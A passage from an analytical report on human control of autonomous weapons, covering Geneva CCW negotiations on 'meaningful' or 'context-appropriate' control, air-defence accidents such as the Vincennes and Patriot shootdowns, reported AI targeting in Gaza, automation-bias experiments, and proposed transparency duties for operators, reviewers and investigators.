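This proposal makes a weapon unlawful until states agree otherwise. In a body that works by consensus, one hostile government could block an exception for naval guns that other states depend on. Those states would be reluctant to join such a treaty unless it already listed the exceptions.

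### Approving each strike or setting bounds

The commander could improve the deployment by confining the munitions, still without a link, to the wood where the drone has just filmed the vehicles and limiting them to ten minutes. Alternatively, the commander could keep the whole square and the two hours but give every munition a camera and a link so that a person approves each strike.

| Account | Tight bounds, no link | Wide bounds, a person approves each strike |
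|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably passes | Passes if the person has enough information about each target |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Passes |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Debatable, since the munitions still cannot respond to a surrender | Passes if the person can see what matters and has time to act |
| Ekelhof | Depends on the earlier planning | Depends on the earlier planning, with one more check at the end |
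| Boulanin and colleagues | Passes if no civilians are in the wood | Doubtful, because the village is still in the square |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails by default | Fails by default, since the person only approves and does not choose |

In May 2025, Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva expert group, asked governments whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly beforehand (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that direct control was not always necessary. Germany expected most control to take place before the weapon selects a target. France stressed the limits that people set in advance, but thought some situations would require more direct control during use.

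Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW Group of Governmental Experts Online Consultations* (2025) agreed that absolute control was unnecessary but said people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before", because someone has to judge proportionality in circumstances that change quickly. The GGE on LAWS (2019) had recorded a similar view. Austria said that people need control in both the development and engagement phases. Brazil and Germany both supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so this disagreement is not simply between those who want human control in the text and those who oppose it.

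Whether human control is meaningful depends largely on what counts as one attack. The commander approved the twenty munitions' strikes at launch if they form a single attack, but approved none of them individually if each is a separate attack. The group Article 36 accepts that an attack may involve several strikes but insists that it have limits in space and time. Otherwise armed forces could define an attack so broadly that a commander made one legal judgement for a whole operation, within which individual strikes might be unlawful. The group considers this a reason not to rely on national weapons reviews, because the technology under review would be loosening the legal test that reviewers apply.

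Tighter limits on search area and time can partly replace human approval. Suppose a civilian machine that the munitions could mistake for armour turns up, on average, once for every 100 square kilometres searched for an hour. The original deployment covers 100 × 2 = 200 square-kilometre-hours, so the crew should expect two such machines. The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent. Halving the sides of the square and quartering the time reduces the coverage to 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 square-kilometre-hours and the chance to about 12 per cent. The rate is invented, and the calculation leaves out machinery already there at launch.

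If the bounds are tight enough, the person has in effect chosen the targets. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation told the expert group that it matters who determines the target, not precisely when the engagement happens. Limiting the weapon to the wood comes close to meeting that test, because the crew has seen the particular vehicles it wants to destroy, whereas letting it attack anywhere in the square does not.

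A single operator could approve twenty strikes in two hours, an average of one every six minutes, unless they came in bursts. Jamming is a bigger obstacle than the operator's time, because it could make munitions that need approval useless. Approval may also add little control if the operator sees a blurred picture for three seconds or trusts the software too readily.

Setting a weapon's limits before launch is enough for meaningful human control if what the commander knows at launch is likely to remain true until the last strike. A gap of two hours between launch and the last strike might be acceptable over an empty stretch of sea, but not beside a village, where a person should look at each target. Human Rights Watch gives a reason for caution even about empty places. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say they would be safe against tanks in a desert, but armies that owned them repeatedly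 used them in towns.

### Three wordings

Diplomats have argued at length about the adjective. The table shows what a government could claim about the original deployment under each wording.

| Wording | What it requires | What a government could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | A substantial minimum of control in every context | That the launch decision was substantial enough, although it could not argue that a convenient setting made control unnecessary |
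| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Judgement, at a level suited to the weapon and its use | That a careful decision before launch was enough, with no control afterwards |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Both judgement and control, in amounts that vary with the situation | That the area, time and target limits were sufficient control for this particular square |

Article 36 prefers "meaningful" but does not insist on it. It prefers the word because it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context, and because it suggests human meaning rather than a bureaucratic or technical procedure. "Appropriate" comes from the American directive, and a third wording comes from the Geneva drafts.

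The chair explained the third wording in his *Background paper on context-appropriate human judgement and control and the critical functions of LAWS*, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). As Human Rights Watch describes it, the paper implied that a kill switch is a form of direct control and pre-set parameters a form of indirect control. The paper cautioned that the usefulness of parameters depends on their quality. It discussed control only as a way to comply with IHL, leaving out human rights law and ethics.

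On that reading, a government could defend using the twenty munitions without a kill switch if it could show its parameters suited the place. It would have to discuss the village, the farm machinery and the two hours, because they are the context. Ireland listed factors that should matter, including the presence of civilians, how hard the targets are to distinguish, and how predictable the weapon is. But the government would assess these factors itself. Human Rights Watch objected that the level of control should determine which contexts are acceptable, "not the other way around".

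Whether a rule says "judgement" or "control" also matters. At the same consultation, South Africa used "judgement" for higher-level decisions about when and how to use a weapon, and "control" for operating it directly. Australia counted design, testing and pre-set parameters as control too. A commander who thinks carefully about the village and then launches munitions that nobody can stop has exercised judgement but, in South Africa's sense, little control. An operator with an abort button has some control, but cannot judge well if nobody has told them about the village. A rule that mentions only judgement or only control would miss one of these failures.

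By late 2025 many states accepted the compromise. A joint paper submitted to the CCW (2025) noted "growing convergence" around it. According to a United Nations transcript, Austria and Belgium supported it but would have preferred the word "meaningful", and Australia called it a "pragmatic compromise". Australia regarded human control only as a means of complying with IHL, not as a separate legal requirement. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the phrase. The American delegation said that putting judgement and control "in a single package" gave states more room to interpret the standard differently.

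The chair partly acknowledged that the standard was new. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that he moved it from the part of the draft on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons.

### Is the phrase empty?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that, without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that appears to settle the problem while everyone understands it differently. Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement "little more than an empty box". The worked example supports them, because serious attempts to define the idea lead to different answers about the same twenty munitions. Two governments could therefore sign a treaty containing the phrase and carry on with incompatible practices.

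Article 36 replies that critics of "meaningful human control" focus on the wrong word. "Appropriate", "sufficient" and "effective" are just as vague until states specify what each requires, and in *Evaluating human control* Article 36 describes its own phrase as a placeholder. This is a fair answer to critics who prefer another adjective, but it does not show that a treaty should contain a placeholder.

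The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof offers a stronger defence of an imprecise standard in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She argues that states can agree on such a standard before they agree about every weapon, and can adapt it as the technology changes. A fixed rule, such as a thirty-minute limit on searches, would be clear but might be too strict at sea and too lax in a city. Governments can work out what an open standard requires through military manuals, weapons reviews and responses to particular incidents, much as they have done with "feasible" precautions.

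Crootof also proposes that the existing protections of IHL set a minimum for interpreting "meaningful human control". A government could not call its control meaningful if the attack was indiscriminate, and no one should read the phrase as requiring a manual procedure that would make attacks less discriminating.

The negotiations have already given the phrase some content. Article 36 told the 2025 consultation that the draft's specific measures would turn a shorthand into obligations. South Korea wanted a footnote or a one-page explanation, and Austria suggested an annex with examples of good practice. The United States wanted to include the measures but not the phrase. Omitting it would make little difference for most weapons, but it could matter for a weapon that nobody foresaw. A new kind of swarm might comply with every listed limit and still behave in ways its operators could not follow.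 If the treaty included a general standard, critics could argue that the swarm lacked human control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) repeated the call for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control, but treated the exact term as less important.

Crootof's defence depends on governments being able to see and criticise one another's practice. In 2013 Article 36 noted that Britain published neither its weapons reviews nor its rules of engagement. Practice can also weaken a standard. Bode (2025) points out that military uses of AI may change how states interpret existing legal norms and may create new ones, with human control as her main example. If several armies regularly sent munitions on two-hour searches near villages without a communications link, and nobody objected, their lawyers could eventually cite this as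 what "meaningful" control normally involves. Crootof's minimum would still rule out indiscriminate attacks but would not stop the human role from shrinking within the law. To prevent that, governments would have to publish how they apply the standard to particular types of weapon, including the longest search and the largest area they allow without a person checking the target.

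## Whether human operators control automated weapons in practice

Rules on human control assume that an operator who can stop a mistaken attack will often do so. Much of the evidence on this comes from official inquiries into air-defence accidents in 1988 and 2003, in which crews who were free to hold their fire shot down an airliner and two allied jets. Later evidence comes from experiments and from press reports about software that recommends targets. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, but it raises the same question of whether human approval prevents mistaken attacks.

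### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system linked a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. The captain himself decided to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the event from recordings of what the system had displayed and which buttons the crew had pressed.

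The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and headed towards the ship, which was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aegis correctly tracked it as a climbing aircraft sending a civilian identification code. But one operator's identification equipment did not follow moving aircraft automatically, and he left it pointing near the airport for almost 90 seconds. The equipment picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and he attached this code to the airliner. The crew began to call the airliner an F-14 fighter.

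The captain learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He told his superiors he intended to engage at 20 nautical miles, but waited when the airliner reached that distance. In the last half minute, an operator reported that it was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him. The large screens the captain was watching could not display altitude. The airliner had not answered repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilot was not listening to the emergency frequency. The captain fired when it was about nine miles away.

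The crew believed one another over the machine's data, which were correct, so this was not automation bias. Navy medical specialists suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to a story they already believe. The crew had received warnings of an attack over the holiday weekend, and they knew that an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

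The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. General Crist, who headed the regional command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at the airliner's true altitude could still have attacked. The American military was investigating itself, and Crowe mainly blamed Iran, but the finding that the crew misread correct data reflected badly on the navy.

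A fully automatic ship might still have shot down the airliner. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so someone would have had to write a rule for an unidentified aircraft that came from a partly military airfield and ignored warnings. Under a rule to fire at 20 miles, the ship would have fired sooner than the captain did.

### Patriot and two allied jets

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's operators saw a symbol on their display indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. They sent the electronic query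 that friendly aircraft answer automatically and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not indicate. Patriot's computer applied very broad criteria, based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met those criteria when it began its descent. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

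The crew also had little other information to check the display against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with another battery. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that coalition aircraft also used. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

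In April another Patriot engagement killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Having three groups of operators did not prevent the error, perhaps because they relied on similar data.

American Patriot units made eleven engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. Real missiles were so rare that even this low rate of false alarms produced a large share of the engagements.

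The board described Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic". This suited the heavy missile attacks it was designed for, but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The identification system's poor performance had already shown up in many training exercises. However, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, asked researchers how crews had developed what he called an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley (2007) of the Army Research Laboratory traced the problem to decisions made years before the war in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training did not include this information. Crews practised fixed drills, and the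 army often gave key positions to inexperienced people. An army board of inquiry concluded that nobody should entrust such a lethal weapon to crews with so little training.

The crews had gradually gone from operating the weapon to supervising its computer, but their training had not changed to match. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley cautions against blaming the operators, who largely did what the army had taught them.

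The Patriot crews trusted their machines too much, but the captain of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake, so telling operators to be sceptical is not enough. They also need information that lets them judge whether the machine is right in a particular case, and time to use it.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts reached a similar conclusion in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems that included these accidents. They argue that automation has left operators with a role both minimal and impossible. Operators do little most of the time, then have seconds to correct a system they may not understand. In their view, meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system selects targets, where it is weak, and the surrounding situation, and to be able to question the machine's choice. They also argue that states have gradually established a weak standard of human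 control by accepting air-defence systems that do not meet these conditions.

That study explains well how supervision fails, but studying accidents cannot show how often it works, because inquiries rarely examine crews that rightly ignore a false alarm. The day before the Vincennes fired, for instance, the crew of another American ship, the USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 that they considered a possible threat. Measuring how much difference operators make would require counting the mistaken attacks they prevented as well as those they approved.

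### Lavender and the war with Iran

People using targeting software usually have more time to decide than an air-defence crew, at least in principle. Lavender, the Israeli system mentioned earlier, reportedly rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Officers decided whether to attack the people it marked, and other personnel carried out the strikes.

The main claims come from an investigation by Yuval Abraham that the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published in April 2024. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that the Lavender software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They said the army knew the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, a figure from a manual check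 of a sample.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the conditions of international law. The officers were describing their own work, and their accounts are detailed and broadly consistent. But outsiders cannot check the sample behind the 10 per cent figure, or tell how many units approved targets in 20 seconds. It is also possible that the army ordered an independent examination of every target and that officers did not follow the order.

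If the officers are right, the army chose the time limit, whereas the Patriot crew believed a missile would hit them within about a minute. A man whom software has marked as a militant usually poses no immediate danger to the officer reviewing his file, so the officer could take an hour. A force might still hurry because it wants to strike more targets or fears losing track of one, but a commander can weigh those reasons against the risk of killing the wrong person.

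Much less is public about AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. In August Stop Killer Robots wrote that reports had linked American use of military AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians. It cited a March Bloomberg article about the US military's reliance on AI to speed up its operations. Faster operations do not prove that software caused any particular death, since officers can also pick a wrong target from an old map. A Pentagon official said in 2026 that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions, but that does not establish how much control the human had. It would help to know how many recommendations the software made, how long officers spent on each one and how many they rejected.

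### Experiments on advice to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily a machine could change people's minds. Their first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online. Each person completed twelve rounds of a simulated drone mission, which went as follows:

1. Eight images flashed by for 650 milliseconds each, half of them marked as enemies and half as civilian allies.
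2. One image reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which it had been.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. It had warned participants that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its advice was random.
4. The participant could change the answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. The random advice made them much less accurate:

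| Experiment | Initially correct | Correct after the robot disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| University, 135 people | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| Online, 423 people | 65.0% | 41.3% |

A humanlike appearance had little effect. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. The robot's perceived intelligence mattered more, and people who rated it highly were more likely to change their answers. When the robot agreed, participants became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. An officer may therefore feel surer after software confirms a target without having better evidence that the target is correct.

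Participants used some judgement of their own. They changed their answers less often when they had been right at first, or when they had identified the target as civilian. They were also unsure of what they had seen, and it is reasonable for an unsure person to follow an adviser they think is better at the task. Participants were wrong to think the adviser was better, but they could not discover this because nobody told them whether their answers were right. Officers who never learn whether a strike killed the right person are in a similar position.

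The experiments did not try to reproduce military targeting. Trained analysts can request more intelligence, consult colleagues and study an image for longer. They may also face pressures that the participants did not, such as a commander who wants more targets. It is therefore unclear whether they would defer to the system more or less often than the participants did.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

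That pattern suggests a short introduction to a targeting system might do more harm than good if it gives officers confidence without teaching them how the system fails. However, Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew rather than assigning them different amounts of training. People who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as education, so the study cannot show what a course would do. The participants were also members of the public rather than military operators.

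### How many errors a reviewer lets through

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 10 per cent of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches one error in five stops 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations and approves the other 80. If the reviewer also approves all 900 correct ones, 80 of the 980 approved targets are wrong, so having a person approve every strike has only reduced the error rate from 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent.

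The time per decision varies across the table. The catch rates are invented, because nobody appears to have published real ones for military target review. Another assumption is that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation.

| Time per decision | Total time for 1,000 | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
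| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 80% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

If these rates were right, lengthening each review from 20 seconds to ten minutes would prevent 60 wrong approvals and take about 161 extra hours. Ten officers could do that work in two long days each, which is little time to save so many lives.

Extra time helps only if the reviewer has useful information to examine. An officer who checks only that a target is male will never notice that the software has mistaken one man for another, however long the check takes. Nor will an officer who sees only the phone records that caused the mistake. To catch it, the officer would need separate evidence, such as a recent photograph or a report from another source.

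If one reviewer catches one error in five, 80 of every 100 wrong targets get through. A second reviewer who catches errors at the same rate, independently of the first, reduces that to 64. If both miss the same errors because they see the same data, the number stays at 80. The F/A-18 shootdown looks more like the second case, since operators at three sites made the same mistake.

Better software would reduce the errors directly. If only 1 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, only ten wrong targets would get through even without review. But a force could use the improved software to generate 10,000 recommendations. That would again produce 100 errors, and a reviewer who caught one in five would again approve 80. The reviewer would also see only one error in every hundred cases, which makes it harder to stay alert.

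### Set limits beforehand or improve the review?

Some people conclude from this evidence that approval is often nominal, and that real control has to come from limits people set before an attack. The Tornado case supports this view. Narrower criteria based on Iraq's actual missiles, or a flight route planned around the batteries, might have prevented the shootdown even with the same crew. After the war, the Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which, like the other two measures, don't depend on someone making the right choice within a minute.

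But people can also set bad limits. Patriot's broad criteria were one such limit, chosen beforehand and without time pressure. The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures, which had been written without considering the batteries' positions. A preset limit also cannot account for problems that the people who set it did not foresee, such as an identification system that fails without warning the pilot.

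Others conclude that training, time and better displays can restore the operator's control, as official reviews did after both sets of accidents. The Vincennes investigators recommended showing altitude on the large screens and making the identification equipment follow the aircraft under examination. They also suggested missile exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners. After 2003 the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control over the system and to train on confusing scenarios with surprises. The army developed new Patriot software to correct many of the problems and arranged an operational test, with Hawley's team evaluating how well people could use the software.

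Most of these were recommendations based on what had gone wrong, not tested remedies. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with colleagues, ran some of the better-known tests in 2000, using simulated flight tasks. In one study, training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed a wrong instruction from the computer, but did not help them notice problems the computer had failed to report. Two-person crews did no better than individuals. In another study, people made fewer such errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

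These results suggest that training can help operators catch a false target on the screen, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. It may help less when the software fails to point out a civilian. The finding on accountability is encouraging, but officers have a reason not to look carefully if their superiors judge them by the number of targets they approve per day rather than by their wrong approvals.

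More human control also increases the risk of letting a real attack through. If Patriot crews had questioned every track, they might have spared both aircraft but missed one of the nine missiles, which commanders feared could carry chemical warheads. Nobody can check every track during a heavy attack. A force could allow automatic fire in those conditions and require approval at quieter times, but someone must then notice when the situation has changed. In 2003 the batteries kept using a procedure suited to heavy attacks while thousands of friendly flights passed overhead.

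The two conclusions are compatible. The evidence suggests relying on approval as a safeguard where operators have separate information, enough time to use it and permission to refuse. Where they lack any of these, a force should not count their approval as control, and should instead limit targets, areas and times more tightly. Hawley seems to have remained doubtful about training in practice. In his 2017 CNAS essay *Patriot Wars*, he argued that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated one.

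Armed forces could test whether operators control a weapon in practice by mixing known errors into exercises, as the Vincennes investigators proposed with their imitation airliners, and counting how many the operators catch at realistic speed. A state that claimed its officers controlled a weapon by approving each strike could then say how many wrong strikes they would stop. The December 2025 Geneva draft told states to counter automation bias but set no such test.

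## What a transparency requirement would demand

A rule that targeting algorithms must be possible to understand and check has to specify who must be able to understand them and what those people need to know. Publishing Patriot's source code, for example, would not have helped the crews who operated it in 2003, whose training had left out the system's known errors.

### Operators, reviewers, investigators and outsiders

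Operators with a minute to decide cannot read code, so they need to learn beforehand what the weapon recognises and in which conditions it makes mistakes. During an attack, they need to see what an alert is based on. If the Patriot display in Kuwait had shown that the computer had classified the Tornado largely by its flight path, the crew could have seen how weak the evidence was.

The official who conducts a weapons review has months to do it and can use far more detail. For a munition that uses a trained vision model to search for artillery, the reviewer needs the test results for each kind of terrain and weather, a description of the training images, and a list of known failures. A single figure for overall accuracy would not show, for example, that every training image of a combine harvester was taken in a summer field. A reviewer who knows this can ask for tests with harvesters under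 snow.

Investigators need records of the particular attack. The Vincennes investigators relied on the ship's recordings of its displays and button presses to show that the crew had misread correct data. For an autonomous weapon, a useful log would record the software version, the target profile, the limits on area and time, who authorised the launch, the objects the weapon evaluated, and any attempt to abort.

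A munition that explodes usually destroys its recorder, so it has to transmit the log first. Over a link carrying 100 kilobits a second, a one-kilobyte summary of a detection takes less than a tenth of a second to send, but a 200-kilobyte photograph takes 16 seconds, perhaps longer than the final dive. If jamming blocks both, investigators still have whatever the crew recorded at launch. They can run the same software on similar scenes, but they cannot know what images the camera captured.

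Other governments and the public have less need to know why one munition dived on one lorry. They want evidence that the state follows the rules it claims to follow, including when nobody is looking. A duty for each group might read as follows:

| Who needs the information | Draft duty |
|---|---|
| Operator | States shall give everyone who activates or supervises an autonomous weapon a tested account of what it attacks, when it errs and what its alerts are based on. |
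| Weapons reviewer | States shall not field an autonomous weapon until its reviewers have received its test results, a description of its training data and a list of its known failures. |
| Investigator | States shall record and retain enough data on each attack to reconstruct what the weapon detected, how its software and settings led to the attack, and who authorised it. |
| Other states and the public | States shall publish regular reports on their reviews and investigations of autonomous weapons, and let an independent auditor with security clearance confirm them. |

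### Four adjectives in the Geneva drafts

The Geneva drafts summarised most of this in four words: predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A speaker from Nottingham University defined these terms on 3 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Reliability is the probability that the weapon functions correctly, and predictability means that people can anticipate its behaviour in foreseeable conditions. Explainability means that people can understand its inputs, outputs and performance. Traceability means keeping enough records to reconstruct what the weapon did.

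Reviewers would rely most on predictability and reliability, operators on explainability, and investigators on traceability. A state could provide all four without giving other states any access.

The words came and went several times:

| Version | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier rolling text | Effects must be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use" | Human Rights Watch |
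| December 2025 | The sentence is gone | Human Rights Watch |
| July 2026 draft report | All four requirements are back, in paragraph 39(c) | ICRC |
| 3 September 2026 | "Explainable" is gone, while the other three remain | United Nations |
| Adopted report, September 2026 | All four are gone | Human Rights Watch |

In early 2026, Human Rights Watch asked for the sentence to be restored, without naming who had wanted it removed. It argued that the four characteristics are essential for meaningful human control. At a consultation covered by Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants also complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

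According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, the chair told delegates that the July draft incorporated his rolling text of 5 June, so the words had presumably returned by then. The ICRC defended the restored paragraph, arguing that it and the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit together put the existing legal prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

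### Who wanted the words changed

On 2 September delegations debated the paragraph, numbered 40(c) in the chair's latest suggestions. According to the United Nations transcript, Peru, Spain and Mexico spoke in support. Peru and Spain saw the concepts as necessary for complying with IHL, and Mexico saw them as a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. Australia, Singapore and Japan backed a French proposal to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia explained that the weapon has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, but does not have to be perfectly so.

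Britain objected to the word "traceable". Its delegate said that in technical use the word generally means that people can reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs, not that they can trace a weapon back to an accountable decision maker. Britain considered the technical meaning so close to explainability that the text could refer to explainability alone.

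The chair's revised draft the next morning kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable". According to the United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations, which he did not name, did not regard the terms as agreed under IHL or as having a shared interpretation, and that he had tried to clarify what the terms required.

That afternoon the United States said it would prefer to delete the whole subparagraph. It objected to the terminology and wanted this paragraph and the next two to state that their purpose was compliance with IHL. Israel supported the deletion and objected to "traceable" because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. Türkiye asked only for a qualifier before "predictable", arguing that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system or a human operator. Russia's comments on the paragraph concerned a simpler sentence about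 testing (all from the United Nations transcript).

Israel's complaint about vagueness had some basis, since Britain and the Nottingham speaker had described traceability differently. Britain used it to mean the origins of the software, which a reviewer would examine, while the Nottingham speaker used it to mean the record of what the weapon did. But this is a reason to define the word. The objection about IHL is weaker. Switzerland asked how an attacker could estimate collateral damage from a weapon whose effects it could not predict, and Pakistan could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability.

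A compromise seemed possible. Pakistan would accept qualifiers and did not want absolute predictability. Ireland, Pakistan and Switzerland were willing to consider the American request for a link to IHL. Austria, Belgium, Panama and Peru also defended the paragraph, and six more delegations were waiting to speak when the chair postponed the discussion. By the time the group adopted its report the next night, the four words had been deleted. The United States and Israel are the states on record as asking for the deletion. The final deal was apparently made in informal talks, so the transcripts do not show who insisted to the end or what they offered in return.

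### The duty that survived

The adopted report retains a more general requirement. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report's risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. He had explained on 3 September that ensuring people understand a weapon is difficult, so the text would instead ensure that understanding is possible.

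This is a significant change for the operator. The earlier rolling text required the people responsible for using a weapon to be able to follow its effects, but the chair's summary does not specify who must understand them. Under the summary's wording, a munition's effects "can be understood" if the manufacturer's engineers can explain it and have written a 900-page manual, even if the crew has seen only a two-page card.

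In a joint statement on 2 September, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security pointed out that predictability was also implicit in the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, and reliability in the provisions on testing and bias. They found traceability the least represented of the four properties elsewhere in the draft, and proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to recount and review how the weapons functioned (United Nations transcript).

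Nothing in the chair's account of the adopted report suggests that states took up this proposal. Utrecht wanted to insert it in the paragraph on internal mechanisms for dealing with incidents, but by 3 September that paragraph had been weakened and no longer mentioned investigation or reporting. The British delegate remarked that the sentence now seemed to lack an object. The chair said he had kept the essence without interfering in states' internal matters.

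Removing the references to design and development makes investigators' work even harder. Brazil had argued that the design phase is the most critical for ensuring later compliance. For example, a force that first considers logging when it deploys a munition may find that the munition has no spare memory or radio capacity.

Supporters can try to restore the wording in 2027 and 2028. Ireland considered the elements non-exhaustive and wanted the concepts kept in some form so that later negotiators could carry them forward. Even a restored duty might not be legally binding, since the new mandate leaves the experts to recommend the instrument's legal nature, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

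### Secrecy, commercial rights and deception

In the exchange over the four words, the objectors complained about unclear terms and hardly mentioned secrecy. Türkiye raised secrecy the following day, putting on record that nothing in the final report should be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets" (United Nations transcript).

Part of the concern is military, because test results can reveal the range at which a sensor stops working, and training images can reveal what a country's spies and satellites have photographed. Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting their work. A firm that has spent years collecting and labelling pictures of armoured vehicles would lose much of its advantage if a competitor received them.

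Deception is the most serious of these worries. The list of known failures is the document a reviewer most needs, but an enemy would also want it most. An enemy who learns that a munition fails to recognise vehicles under a certain kind of netting will use that netting. One who learns exactly what triggers an attack could build cheap decoys to waste munitions, or place decoys beside a hospital and blame the attacker for the result.

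Secrecy protects a weapon less once it is in wide use, because some munitions fail to explode and the enemy can examine them. Ukrainian specialists studied the wreckage of Russian drones to work out how the drones had selected their target in Zaporizhzhia. Encryption and self-erasing memory make such work harder, but a state still takes a considerable risk if it relies on the enemy never discovering a weakness in its weapon.

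These are good reasons not to publish source code, training data or lists of failures, but poor reasons to withhold information from a country's own operators, reviewers and investigators. The earlier rolling text asked only for disclosure to those people.

### Graded access

A state can give different people access to different information. It could adopt three grades:

- Inside the state, operators would receive the account of the weapon's behaviour and reviewers would receive the test and training records.
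- An auditor with security clearance, from outside the department that buys and uses the weapon, could examine those records and the attack logs, and publish only conclusions.
- After a serious incident, the state would release the relevant part of the log to an investigation, and a summary to the victims' government and the public.

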